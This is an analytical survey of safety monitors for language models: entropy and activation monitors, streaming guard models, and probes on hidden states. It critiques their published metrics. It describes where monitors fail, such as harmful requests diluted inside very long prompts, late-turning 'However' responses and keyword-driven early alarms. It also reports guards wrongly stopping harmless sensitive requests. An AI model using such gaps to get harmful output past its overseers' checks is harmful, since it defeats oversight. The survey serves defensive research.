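For a classifier, the clearest example of an unfamiliar input is one from a new class. A network that outputs a steering angle has no list of classes, so its designer can't define unfamiliar inputs this way. The designer can still look for unusual inputs, but must decide how unusual an input has to be to count as unfamiliar, as with the brightness of the photographs.

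Errors are also harder to define, as with the steering networks that SelfOracle monitored. Ferreira and colleagues note that someone has to set the limit above which an error counts as a failure, and this choice affects how good a monitor looks. Suppose three predictions are off by 1, 3 and 8 degrees, and a monitor raises an alarm only on the last. Its detection rate is 50% if the limit is 2 degrees and 100% if the limit is 5 degrees.

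The returns can avoid such a sharp limit by penalizing larger errors more heavily. They can also depend on the situation, since an error of 3 degrees is more serious beside a cliff than in an empty car park. Xie and colleagues later adopted the three measures for language models, where the designer must similarly decide how bad a translation has to be before it counts as a failure. The designer cannot use the prompt's unfamiliarity to settle this, because an unusual prompt may produce a good translation and an ordinary prompt a bad one.

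## The 2024 benchmark that applied older monitors to language models

In April 2024, Xie and colleagues tested whether monitors from the older field work on language models. Earlier researchers had mostly judged a language model's output after it was complete, and the new benchmark was meant to cover monitoring during generation. It includes eight monitoring methods (one of which raises alarms at random), eight models and seven datasets. The models, which range from LLaMA-7B to GPT-4, are all several generations old now, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

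### How early people recognize an unsafe output

Before testing any monitor, Xie and colleagues ran a pilot study to find out whether an output can be identified as unsafe from its beginning. They took 50 unsafe outputs per dataset, cut each one off at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and showed the fragments to people and automatic judges.

Given only the first quarter of each output, people recognized about 88% of the false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while automatic judges recognized 64%. On RealToxicityPrompt, where a model continues the opening of a text, people recognized 71% of the toxic continuations and the judges 78%. With 50 outputs per dataset, the difference on RealToxicityPrompt amounts to three or four outputs and could easily be chance.

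The 88% figure is surprisingly high because an answer to a TruthfulQA question is often a single sentence, and a quarter of it may be only a few words. Someone who knows the misconception behind the question can probably guess how the sentence will end, so people may have based their judgments partly on the question.

Code was much harder, with people recognizing 8% of the faulty programs from the first quarter of the code and only 15% from the first three quarters. A function that computes an average may be correct until its last line divides by the wrong number, and even then a reader can overlook the mistake. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, catch such errors easily but usually need the finished program.

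The pilot is seriously limited because every fragment came from an unsafe output. A checker who called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. The results therefore give detection rates but no false alarm rate, and can't show whether people could tell the start of an unsafe answer from the start of a safe one. The cut points also depend on the output's final length, which is unavailable to a monitor while the model is still generating text.

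### Moving activation monitors from images to text

The benchmark includes monitors that use boxes or clusters to describe the activations seen in training. Xie and colleagues cite *Into the Unknown* for what they call the "quantitative method". In that paper, Lukina and colleagues measured how far an image's activations lie from the centre of a group.

These methods need some adaptation because a language model computes new activations for every token and its answer doesn't belong to a class. The designer has to decide which layer to read, which tokens to include, and what to use in place of classes. LLaMA-7B has 32 blocks, each with 4,096 values per token.

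The paper doesn't state which layer the monitors read or, more seriously for a study of online monitoring, how much of an output a monitor had read when it gave its verdict. Without this information, readers can't compare the monitors' scores with those from the pilot study or work out the monitors' detection delay.

### Low scores and failed tests as hazards

Xie and colleagues count a translation as unsafe if it has a low BLEU score, and code as unsafe if it fails its unit tests.

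BLEU measures how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a reference translation. Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday" and the model writes "They put the meeting off to Friday". The meaning is the same, but no three-word sequence matches, so the standard formula gives a score of zero. The paper doesn't state the score below which a translation counted as unsafe, but zero would fall below any positive threshold. The benchmark would therefore have recorded a missed hazard when a monitor correctly accepted this translation.

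Unit tests are a better standard because they check what the program does. But a function that fails on an empty list is usually only a nuisance, and a program that passes every test can still contain a security hole. On these tasks, the benchmark therefore measures whether a monitor detects poor work. This is useful and fits the older field's focus on a network's errors, but "safety gain" here means something much weaker than it did for a car that might hit a pedestrian.

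The definition of "unsafe" also affects the size of the scores, because safety gain cannot exceed the share of unsafe outputs. One monitor had a safety gain of 0.64 on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, which was possible only because at least 64% of the programs failed their tests. If 5% of a newer model's programs failed, a perfect monitor would have a safety gain of 0.05.

### An availability cost above 1

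Some of the availability costs in the benchmark exceed 1, which would be impossible under the simple rule that charges one unit for each correct answer the monitor stops. Xie and colleagues chose different returns. Stopping a safe output costs 2 units, and stopping an unsafe one earns back 0.2. If u is the share of unsafe outputs, this gives

availability cost = 2 · (1 − u) · false alarm rate − 0.2 · safety gain

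Suppose that 30% of a model's outputs are unsafe and a monitor raises an alarm on 96% of all outputs, safe or not. Its safety gain is 0.29 and its availability cost is 1.29. The availability cost exceeds 1 because each lost answer counts twice, not because the system has lost more than all its useful output.

Since u equals safety gain plus residual hazard, the formula can be turned round to recover a false alarm rate from the published measures:

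false alarm rate = (availability cost + 0.2 · safety gain) / (2 · (1 − safety gain − residual hazard))

The false alarm rates are very high. The MBPP monitor with the safety gain of 0.64, which used maximum token entropy as its signal, raised an alarm on about 94% of the programs that passed their tests. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, the box monitor for LLaMA raised an alarm on about 96% of the correct answers.

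The width of the layer may have caused the box monitor's false alarms. So could the number of tokens, if a single unusual token is enough to raise an alarm. It is hard to tell which was the cause without details of the layer and the tokens.

### Which methods separated safe from unsafe

With so many alarms, a high safety gain means little, and the AUROC is a better test of whether a signal carries any information. These are some of the results:

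| Task | Monitor | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Boxes | LLaMA | 0.40 |
| TruthfulQA | Boxes | Alpaca | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA | Average entropy | Average over models | 0.76 |
| RealToxicityPrompt | Clustering | LLaMA | 0.75 |
| RealToxicityPrompt | Clustering | LLaMA2 | 0.77 |
| MBPP | Maximum entropy | – | 0.53 |
| MBPP | Random alarms | – | 0.55 |

The box monitor had the best safety gain on TruthfulQA, but its AUROC there was below chance. With Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, it rated a true answer as more suspicious than a false one in about 70% of pairs, so reversing the score would have produced an AUROC of 0.70. The assumption behind the monitor, that unfamiliar activations indicate errors, therefore failed on this task. One possible reason is that a false answer repeating a popular belief produces ordinary activations, while a true answer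 contradicting the belief produces unusual ones.

Average entropy did much better, which is a little surprising because a model may repeat the misconceptions in this dataset with high confidence. Refusals may have helped, because they count as truthful and models tend to word them in stock phrases with low entropy. A monitor could then score well partly by distinguishing refusals from answers, even if it were poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

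On toxic language, clustering had the highest AUROC for both LLaMA and LLaMA2. This is the clearest case of an activation monitor for image classifiers also working on language models. Toxicity depends largely on word choice and tone, so toxic passages may well have similar activations, whereas false sentences can be about anything. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompt also vary in hostility, and a monitor could detect some of that variation before the model generates any text.

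On code, maximum entropy was no better than random alarms. If 68% of the programs failed their tests, raising alarms at random on 94% of all programs would also give a safety gain of about 0.64. Programmers can name a variable or arrange a loop in many ways, so a single uncertain token is probably weak evidence of whether the program works.

### Checking the tables against the random monitor

The random monitor is a check on the benchmark itself, because its true AUROC is 0.5 and its measured value will vary around that by chance. With 200 unsafe and 100 safe outputs, for instance, the measured value would fall between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of experiments. The random monitor's 0.55 on MBPP is therefore unremarkable, and a difference of 0.02 between two monitors is too small to conclude that one is better.

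The paper gives the random monitor's AUROC on TruthfulQA for Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, as 0.52 in one table and 0.72 in another. The second figure is probably a mistake, because a random monitor couldn't plausibly score 0.72 by chance on a sample of that size. It is nearly as high as the average for entropy, the best result on that task.

In a second apparent error, the quantitative method's figures on MBPP are identical to its figures on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. At least one of the rows is probably wrong, so it is unclear how well the method worked on code. Neither error changes the box monitor's low AUROC, but both are reasons not to rely on small differences anywhere in the results.

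### Boxes "when safety is vital"

Xie and colleagues advise using the box monitor when safety is vital, because of its high safety gain. Their numbers are a poor basis for this advice, because with a false alarm rate of 96%, a user of LLaMA would receive only 4 of every 100 correct answers to Natural Questions. Switching the model off would lose only those 4 answers and would remove the remaining hazard.

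On TruthfulQA, a monitor with an AUROC below 0.5 may be worse than random alarms at the same frequency. Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are false, and that a monitor stops 70% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. For a monitor that only gives a yes or a no, the AUROC is

(1 + detection rate − false alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.7 − 0.9) / 2 = 0.40

which is the value for LLaMA. (The two rates are invented, since other pairs give the same AUROC.) The monitor stops 49 false answers and 27 true ones, 76 in all. Choosing 76 answers at random would stop about 53 false ones and 23 true ones, and so would be safer and also less costly.

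A designer who needs a high detection rate can get one from any adjustable signal by changing the threshold, but should start with the signal that best separates safe from unsafe answers. On TruthfulQA, that would be average entropy, with an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores of true and false answers both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a monitor using this signal could detect 95% of false answers while suppressing about 74% of true ones, which is clearly better than stopping nearly everything. With the false alarm rate held to 5%, it would detect only about 26% of false answers.

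None of these monitors seems suitable as the only safeguard where safety is vital. Average entropy might be good enough for choosing which answers to send to a slower check, where a false alarm would use some extra computation but the user would still get the answer.

### Closed models and combined monitors

The benchmark can't show whether activation monitors would work on GPT-4, because outside researchers have no access to its hidden states. The evidence on box-based and cluster-based monitors therefore comes only from open models, which were weaker at the time.

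Xie and colleagues also explored combining several monitors into one verdict, and they regard this as promising. How much it can help depends on whether each monitor contributes information. Suppose that monitor A detects 80% of unsafe outputs with a false alarm rate of 20%, and monitor B raises an alarm on 95% of everything. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows:

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
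|---|---|---|
| A alone | 80% | 20% |
| Alarm if either raises one | 99% | 96% |
| Alarm only if both do | 76% | 19% |

The first combination has an excellent detection rate but is useless, and the second is almost the same as A alone. Combining monitors would make more sense if one detected toxic language and the other false statements, since each could then catch hazards that the other misses. Their false alarms would also add up, so the designer would have to set the thresholds together.

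Some later work used signals other than entropy and activation regions. On mathematical reasoning and on prompts written to provoke unsafe replies, the calibrated verifier in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* was competitive with more advanced monitors that use sequential statistical tests.

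## Detectors that judge a response while it is being written

Monitors based on entropy or activations flag outputs that look uncertain or unfamiliar, but in the 2024 benchmark these traits often predicted harm poorly. A more direct approach is to train a detector on text that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. Such a detector need not flag a reply that is unusual but harmless, though its makers have to define harm in advance and collect examples of it.

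### Guard models and unfinished text

A guard model is a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard, introduced in 2023, is a well-known example. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a newer one, which receives a list of harm categories, the user's prompt and the finished reply. It then writes a short verdict that gives a label (safe, unsafe or "controversial"), the category of harm, and whether the reply was a refusal. It reads only text, so it is a black-box monitor of the model it guards.

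A designer can use such a guard during generation by giving it each prefix as if it were a complete reply, but this takes a lot of computation. If the guard checks a 1,024-token reply after every 32 tokens and starts afresh each time, it reads 16,896 tokens in total, more than 16 times the length of the reply.

Judging partial responses with a detector trained on complete ones also causes errors. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a detector with 7 billion parameters on finished responses. Its false alarm rate was 6.7% when it judged finished responses and 36.8% when it judged them token by token. Some of the increase comes from giving the detector many more chances to raise an alarm. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the detector, since its best settings were the most cautious ones the researchers tried, and more cautious ones might have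 worked better.

Many of these papers report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 combines a monitor's detection rate and precision, so a monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a precision of 64% has an F1 of 0.71. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.92 on finished responses in the paper's dataset, StreamSafe, but flagged 59% of the safe ones at some point before they were complete. StreamSafe includes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it. On BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 10% of the safe responses, so the rate of false alarms depends heavily on the kind of text.

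### The Streaming Content Monitor

To train a detector on prefixes, Li and colleagues needed to know which parts of a response were harmful. They built FineHarm, a dataset of about 29,000 prompts and responses with a label for every token. They started with about 43,600 responses, some from an existing dataset and some from a language model without safety training, for which three moderation services voted on the labels. They then labelled the tokens in three steps:

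1. A language model splits each response into sentences and labels each sentence harmful or harmless.
2. The researchers keep a harmful response only if it has at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response only if it has none.
3. In each harmful sentence, a grammar tool marks nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words such as "the" and "to" as harmless.

Every word except the grammatical ones gets the label of its sentence, so the labels don't identify which words make a sentence dangerous. In "Use the stolen password to open her email", for example, the words "open" and "email" count as harmful.

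The monitor, called SCM, is a language model with two added scorers. One gives each token a score c_t, based on the prompt and the text so far. The other reads the hidden state at the last token and estimates the probability c_hol that the whole response is harmful. Training minimizes a sum of three losses:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

L_tok penalizes wrong judgements of tokens, and L_hol penalizes wrong judgements of whole responses. L_logic ties the two together with the rule that a harmful response must contain at least one harmful token:

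L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · max_t c_t)

If c_hol is 0.9 and the highest token score is 0.2, this loss is 1.27. It falls to 0.05 if the highest token score is 0.95. The rule works in only one direction, so the loss is almost zero when a token scores 0.95 but c_hol is 0.1. This is consistent with the effect of removing L_logic from the researchers' largest monitor, which lowered the detection rate from 97.2% to 92.4%, but also the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 0.7%.

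After training, SCM no longer uses the whole-response scorer. It stops a response once k tokens have scored at least θ. For the largest version, k was 4 and θ was 0.7. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered the detection rate from about 99% to 91%.

The count of flagged tokens never goes down, so longer harmless responses are more likely to be stopped. If each harmless token had an independent 0.5% chance of scoring above θ, a monitor with k = 4 would stop about 2% of harmless 200-token responses and about 74% of harmless 1,000-token responses.

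### How good the early verdicts are

The largest SCM had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of 0.97. A detector of the same size that judged finished responses scored 0.93, but a smaller one scored 0.98, so early judgement did not clearly beat full-response detection. On average, SCM needed only the first 18% of a harmful response's tokens to detect it. It stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

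These results are impressive, but FineHarm is an easier test than real use. The published counts imply that the filter in step 2 removed about 45% of the harmless responses but only 9% of the harmful ones. Harmless responses with one sentence that looks harmful are the kind that cause false alarms during generation, and the test set excludes them because the researchers filtered the data before splitting it. The remaining harmless responses are also about half as long as the harmful ones, which gives the monitor fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

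The prompts also make early detection easier. About 99% of the harmful responses answer a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of the harmless responses. SCM's input includes the prompt, so it may need only a few words of the response to detect that the model is complying.

### A streaming guard in open release

The Qwen Team released a streaming version of Qwen3Guard alongside the one for finished replies. The streaming version adds small classification layers to a language model and judges each token as it arrives, without rereading the earlier text. Several papers from 2026 use it as their main baseline. Guards such as *PGuard* (2026) aim to save more computation by reading the hidden states of the model that writes the reply.

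The streaming version's training labels mark where a response becomes unsafe. For each prefix of an unsafe response, several language models write continuations. If the finished-reply guard labels at least 85% of the results unsafe or controversial, another language model reads the prefix alone and judges whether it is already unsafe. The boundary is the last token of the shortest prefix that meets both conditions. Tokens before the boundary are labeled safe, and the boundary token and all later ones get the label of the whole response.

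The guard raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row. This prevents false alarms from isolated errors, but not from a harmless phrase that looks dangerous for several words. Across three model sizes, its average F1 on English responses was 0.79 to 0.82, 0.02 to 0.03 below that of the version that judges finished replies.

The Qwen Team also tested the timing of the guard's first alarm on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The alarm fell within that sentence in 86% of them. When responses included the model's reasoning, the guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in only about 67% of cases.

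In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and found that both SCM and Qwen3Guard tended to raise alarms too early. This is compatible with the sentence-level finding, because an alarm on the opening words of an unsafe sentence is correct when scored by sentence but early when scored by token. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to the detectors relying too much on keywords. Some of SCM's speed may therefore come from raising alarms before the text it has processed justifies them.

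### Forecasting harm

An early alarm is a mistake if the monitor's task is to find the point where a response becomes harmful. It may be correct if the task is to predict where the response is heading. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard for this second task. Its target for a prompt x and a prefix y is the expected harm of the completed response:

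V(x, y) = E[O(x, y + continuation)]

Here O is the score between 0 and 1 that a guard model gives the complete text, and E is the average over likely continuations. This expected harm resembles the risk calculated from a Markov chain for a car. To estimate it for a prefix, Kavumba and colleagues had four language models write four continuations each and averaged the 16 scores from a Qwen3Guard model. If 12 continuations score 1 and four score 0, the target is 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number directly from the prefix, so it doesn't need to generate continuations at runtime.

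They illustrate the difference between Qwen3Guard and StreamGuard with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". Suppose 14 of the 16 continuations give instructions and the other two explain that the reader must first get a demolition licence. The share of harmful continuations is 87.5%, high enough for Qwen3Guard's first check to count the prefix as unsafe. But the prefix itself contains no instructions, so the second check should find it safe, which makes the training label "safe". StreamGuard's target is 0.875, well above its usual threshold of 0.5, so it should raise an alarm before the model has revealed anything harmful, but it would also stop the two harmless replies.

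The forecast depends on which models write the continuations. If the monitored model nearly always continues such an opening with a warning, the true risk is low, but StreamGuard's estimate stays high. In the test below, StreamGuard raised 94% of its alarms on time when the researchers used continuations from only one small Llama model, and 86% when they used only a small Qwen model.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 unsafe responses and counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. They measured false alarms on harmless responses from XSTest that share many words with unsafe ones. All the monitors in the table have 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label counts as unsafe.

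| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, average score | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

The last two rows use the most or least harmful continuation instead of the average over continuations. A monitor trained on the most harmful continuation raises alarms earlier but also raises more false alarms. With the average, StreamGuard detected more unsafe responses than Qwen3Guard at a similar false alarm rate. Its mean F1 over six standard datasets was also slightly higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.80, though the version of Qwen3Guard that judges finished replies reached 0.84.

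All the responses in the timing test are unsafe, as in the 2024 pilot study, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. In 91% of the responses, the marked sentence is the first one, so few begin harmlessly and turn harmful later.

### Misleading beginnings

A response can turn harmful very late. One FineHarm response explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide for people who want to do it anyway. Until that word, the prompt is almost the only evidence of harm a monitor has. Li and colleagues found that SCM attended to such conjunctions, which is sensible, but "However" also introduces harmless sentences.

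Harmless text can also look harmful at first. A refusal may repeat the request, as in "I won't explain how to poison a dog", and a news report may quote a threat before condemning it. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a streaming guard that stops a text about preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

Harmless but sensitive requests sometimes went unanswered. On four datasets designed to provoke this error, the average rate was 28% with the smallest streaming version of Qwen3Guard, 17% with the finished-reply version of the same size, and 11% with the largest streaming version. A better model can therefore make up for some of the missing context.

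Wang and colleagues added a slower second check to the small streaming guard. When the guard flags a token, another version of the model predicts how the text will continue, reasons about the whole, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe". This second check reduced the rate from 29% to 7%. But generation continues while the check runs, so an unsafe response may get several words further before the system stops it.

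### Waiting for a verdict

A system can't withdraw text that the user has already read, so Yu and colleagues hold back each sentence until their guard, SentGuard, has approved it. While SentGuard checks one sentence, the language model writes the next, so the user notices a delay mainly at the start. SentGuard detected 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point.

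A system could also hold back the entire reply until an ordinary guard has checked it. The user would then see none of the harmful text that the guard catches, whereas SCM without a buffer lets through 18% of an average harmful response. Streaming detection is therefore not safer than a full check before display, but it shortens the user's wait and avoids wasting computation on replies the system will reject.

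Whether those advantages justify the extra errors depends mostly on the length of the reply. Checking a two-sentence answer once it is complete adds little delay and avoids judging fragments. Few users would accept the wait if a reply took a minute to write, so checking longer replies sentence by sentence seems a reasonable compromise. Holding back each sentence until it has been checked also makes forecasting less valuable.

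### Harms missing from the training data

A detector trained on labelled examples learns only the kinds of harm that those examples include. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SCM may miss harms absent from its training data. When Fang and colleagues tested SCM on responses from three other datasets, its average F1 for the harmful class was 0.75, compared with 0.97 on FineHarm. The drop is not entirely due to unfamiliar harms, because the datasets define harm differently and Fang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. But Qwen3Guard's streaming version did about as well as SCM on those three datasets, which suggests that SCM's near-perfect scores on FineHarm are a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

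The Qwen Team's tests of guards that judge finished replies include a more extreme case. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 0.28 on a set of Chinese responses about politically sensitive topics, although it scored 0.66 or more on the other Chinese response sets. Qwen3Guard, which has a category for false political claims, scored about 0.9 on that set. Llama Guard's makers may not have considered such responses harmful, but for an operator who does, the guard still lets most of them through or flags the wrong ones.

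A cleaner test would remove one kind of harm from the training data and measure how much of it the monitor still catches. The monitor would probably still catch some, since instructions for different crimes have much in common. Other failures have little in common with the labelled examples. For example, a mistake about the dose of a medicine fits none of Qwen3Guard's categories well and may read exactly like correct advice.

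## Probes that read a language model's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's hidden states as input, so it avoids a guard model's need to process the same text again. Like the box and distance monitors for image classifiers, it uses the monitored model's internal activations and adds very little computation. However, a probe needs examples labelled harmful or harmless, or correct or wrong, whereas a box monitor needs a record of normal activations.

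Suppose a layer has two neurons, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in ordinary text. The first varies with the topic, and the second rises when the text is harmful. A harmless text on an odd topic has the activations (5, 0), and a harmful text on a common topic has (0, 1.5). A monitor that scores texts by their distance from the mean gives the harmless text a much higher score, 5 compared with 1.5. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn to ignore the topic.

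### From labelled text to a score

A linear probe computes

s = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight per neuron, and b is a constant. The sum w·h + b is the logit, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of harm. In the example, w = (0, 2) and b = −2 give the harmless text a score of 0.12 and the harmful text a score of 0.73.

An engineer builds the probe in five steps:

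1. Run labelled texts through the language model and save the hidden states at several layers.
2. Choose how to combine the tokens of each text, for instance by averaging their hidden states.
3. Fit w and b so that harmful texts score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0.
4. Compare the layers on texts kept out of the training, and keep the best one.
5. Set the threshold on a calibration set.

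For example, in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fitted each probe on 3,200 prompts and used 800 others to choose which layer of the model to probe, considering every second layer. They then set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts scored at or above it.

A probe can also read all the layers together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) got their best results this way in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 values each, they estimate that the probe needs only about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

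### One score for many tokens

Averaging a probe's logits over tokens works badly when a short harmful passage sits in a long text. If 50 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt have a logit of 8 and the rest have −2, the average is −1.95, almost the same as the −2 for a harmless prompt.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with a cyberattack, then hid such requests in large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

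| Probe | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarm rate, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Average with learned weights | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, moving average | Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | Highest token score from each of several scorers, summed | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

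An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but in a very long text the harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If each of 50 harmful tokens has 1,000 times the weight of each of 900,000 harmless ones, the harmful passage still makes up only about 5% of the weighted average. Kramár and colleagues say this probe raises too many alarms on long texts, but in their results it misses most attacks and raises no false alarms.

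Taking a maximum solves the dilution but makes the probe sensitive to isolated tokens. The moving average in the table is

e_t = 0.5 · z_t + 0.5 · e_{t−1}

where z_t is the logit of token t. If it has settled at −2, a single token with a logit of 8 raises it to 3, enough for an alarm at a threshold of 0. A plain average over the last 10 tokens would reach only −1. That probably explains why the rolling probe has the best balance of errors. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but it made training 22 times as expensive.

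Cunningham and colleagues needed a score at every token of a reply, but their labels applied to whole exchanges. They averaged the logits over 16 tokens and weighted each position t in the training loss in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is that average. A position with an average logit of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with −3. Without these weights, if two exchanges had the same harmless opening and only one later turned harmful, the probe would learn to give the opening a 50% probability of harm. The weights allow the probe to score the opening as harmless and give high scores only to the later passage. For a forecaster such as StreamGuard, which aims to predict later harm, 50% would be the right answer.

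### Extra terms for difficult prompts

A linear probe adds up the contributions of individual neurons, so it can't use interactions between them. For example, if two neurons have activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1) on harmful prompts and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) on harmless ones, no linear probe can separate the two groups. Multiplying the two activations separates them, because the product is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones.

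Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products to the logit:

P(h) = b + w·h + Σ_{k=2..5} Σ_{r=1..64} λ_{k,r} · (u_{k,r}·h)^k

The numbers λ and the vectors u are learned. Squaring u·h multiplies every pair of neurons together, and higher powers multiply larger groups. Oldfield and colleagues first train the linear probe and freeze it, then train the squared term to improve on it, and continue this way up to the fifth power. The classifier can therefore stop after any term and still work.

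This lets the monitor use extra computation only on difficult prompts. It first computes the linear part and stops if the resulting probability is close enough to 0 or 1. With limits of 10% and 90%, the monitor stops at a logit of 3 (a probability of 95%) but goes on to compute the squared term at a logit of 1 (73%). Each extra term requires 64 dot products with the hidden state, compared with one for the linear probe.

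Oldfield and colleagues tested this on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. These are the F1 scores with all five terms:

| Language model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.880 | 0.885 | 0.889 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.855 | 0.855 | 0.856 |
| gpt-oss, 20B | 0.867 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.832 | 0.838 | 0.845 |

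The gain over the linear probe is at most 0.014, which corresponds to a few dozen prompts at most in a test set of about 1,700. Accuracy gains were larger for some kinds of harm, up to 10%. On Gemma, stopping early often matched the full polynomial with only slightly more parameters than the linear probe. The polynomial also takes a prompt's average hidden state as input, so it should be just as prone to dilution in long texts.

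### Anticipating harm in a dialogue

A reply can be polite throughout and still encourage self-harm or give dangerous medical advice. *AERIC* (2026) presents a monitor for such implicit harm. It compresses the hidden state at each token to 128 numbers and computes three linear scores:

- The hazard score f_t estimates whether harmful text will begin within a fixed number of tokens. Its training labels come from FineHarm, which marks where harm starts.
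- The support score c_t is high when the reply resembles safe, supportive help.
- The residual score r_t compares the hidden state with a summary of the prompt. It learns from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt.

The monitor combines them and smooths the result:

g_t = f_t − α·c_t + β·r_t

m_t = 0.3 · g_t + 0.7 · m_{t−1}

The monitor raises an alarm when m_t reaches the threshold. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, its AUROC was 0.714 on DiaSafety, a set of dialogues in which safety depends on context, compared with 0.683 for a streaming version of Qwen3Guard. On a set of harmful and harmless advice, the figures were 0.858 and 0.822. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so the advantage is uncertain. The support score helped most on the advice set, where adding it to the hazard score raised the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.843. Good advice often covers distressing subjects,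 which seem to raise the hazard score even when there is no danger.

The saving in time is much clearer. Generation took 2.3% longer with AERIC and 79% longer with Qwen3Guard.

These AUROC values come from the score at the end of each reply, so they don't show that the monitor anticipates harm. A separate test on harmful requests measured how early the alarms came. In one set, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of the requests, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard. But only AERIC's threshold had been adjusted for the test, to allow alarms on up to 10% of safe examples. The test also counted every alarm as a success, even if the model was refusing the request. Nearly 90% of AERIC's alarms came within the first eight tokens, when it had little text to assess except the prompt.

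### Semantic entropy from a single reply

Probes can also predict properties other than harm, using labels computed without human annotators. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, but computing it requires several sampled answers to each question. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) samples answers to a collection of questions, sorts the questions into high and low semantic entropy, and trains a linear probe to predict the group from a hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs no further samples. The paper also tests probes on the hidden state just before the first token of the answer, which could give a warning before the model has written anything.

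A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has an advantage over one trained on correctness, because it needs no answer key. However, semantic entropy misses confident errors, so the probe will tend to miss them too. A probe trained on correctness could in principle learn to recognize some of them.

### Cheap probes in front of larger classifiers

A probe can read every exchange and pass the doubtful ones to a larger classifier. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe can have a low threshold because its alarms only trigger a second check.

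In Anthropic's earlier cascade, a classifier about a third the size of the main one read everything and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic. This took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the main classifier on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, which lowers the figure to about 0.055. This agrees with their reported eightfold reduction. They also report a fortyfold reduction compared with running a single classifier on everything, but about a factor of three came from a newer, more efficient classifier.

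For the exchanges that the probe passes on, the system combines both logits:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people seeking information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination missed fewer harmful replies than either classifier alone. The probe and the classifier made different mistakes more often than two text classifiers did. On its own, the probe almost matched the larger classifier on these exchanges, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

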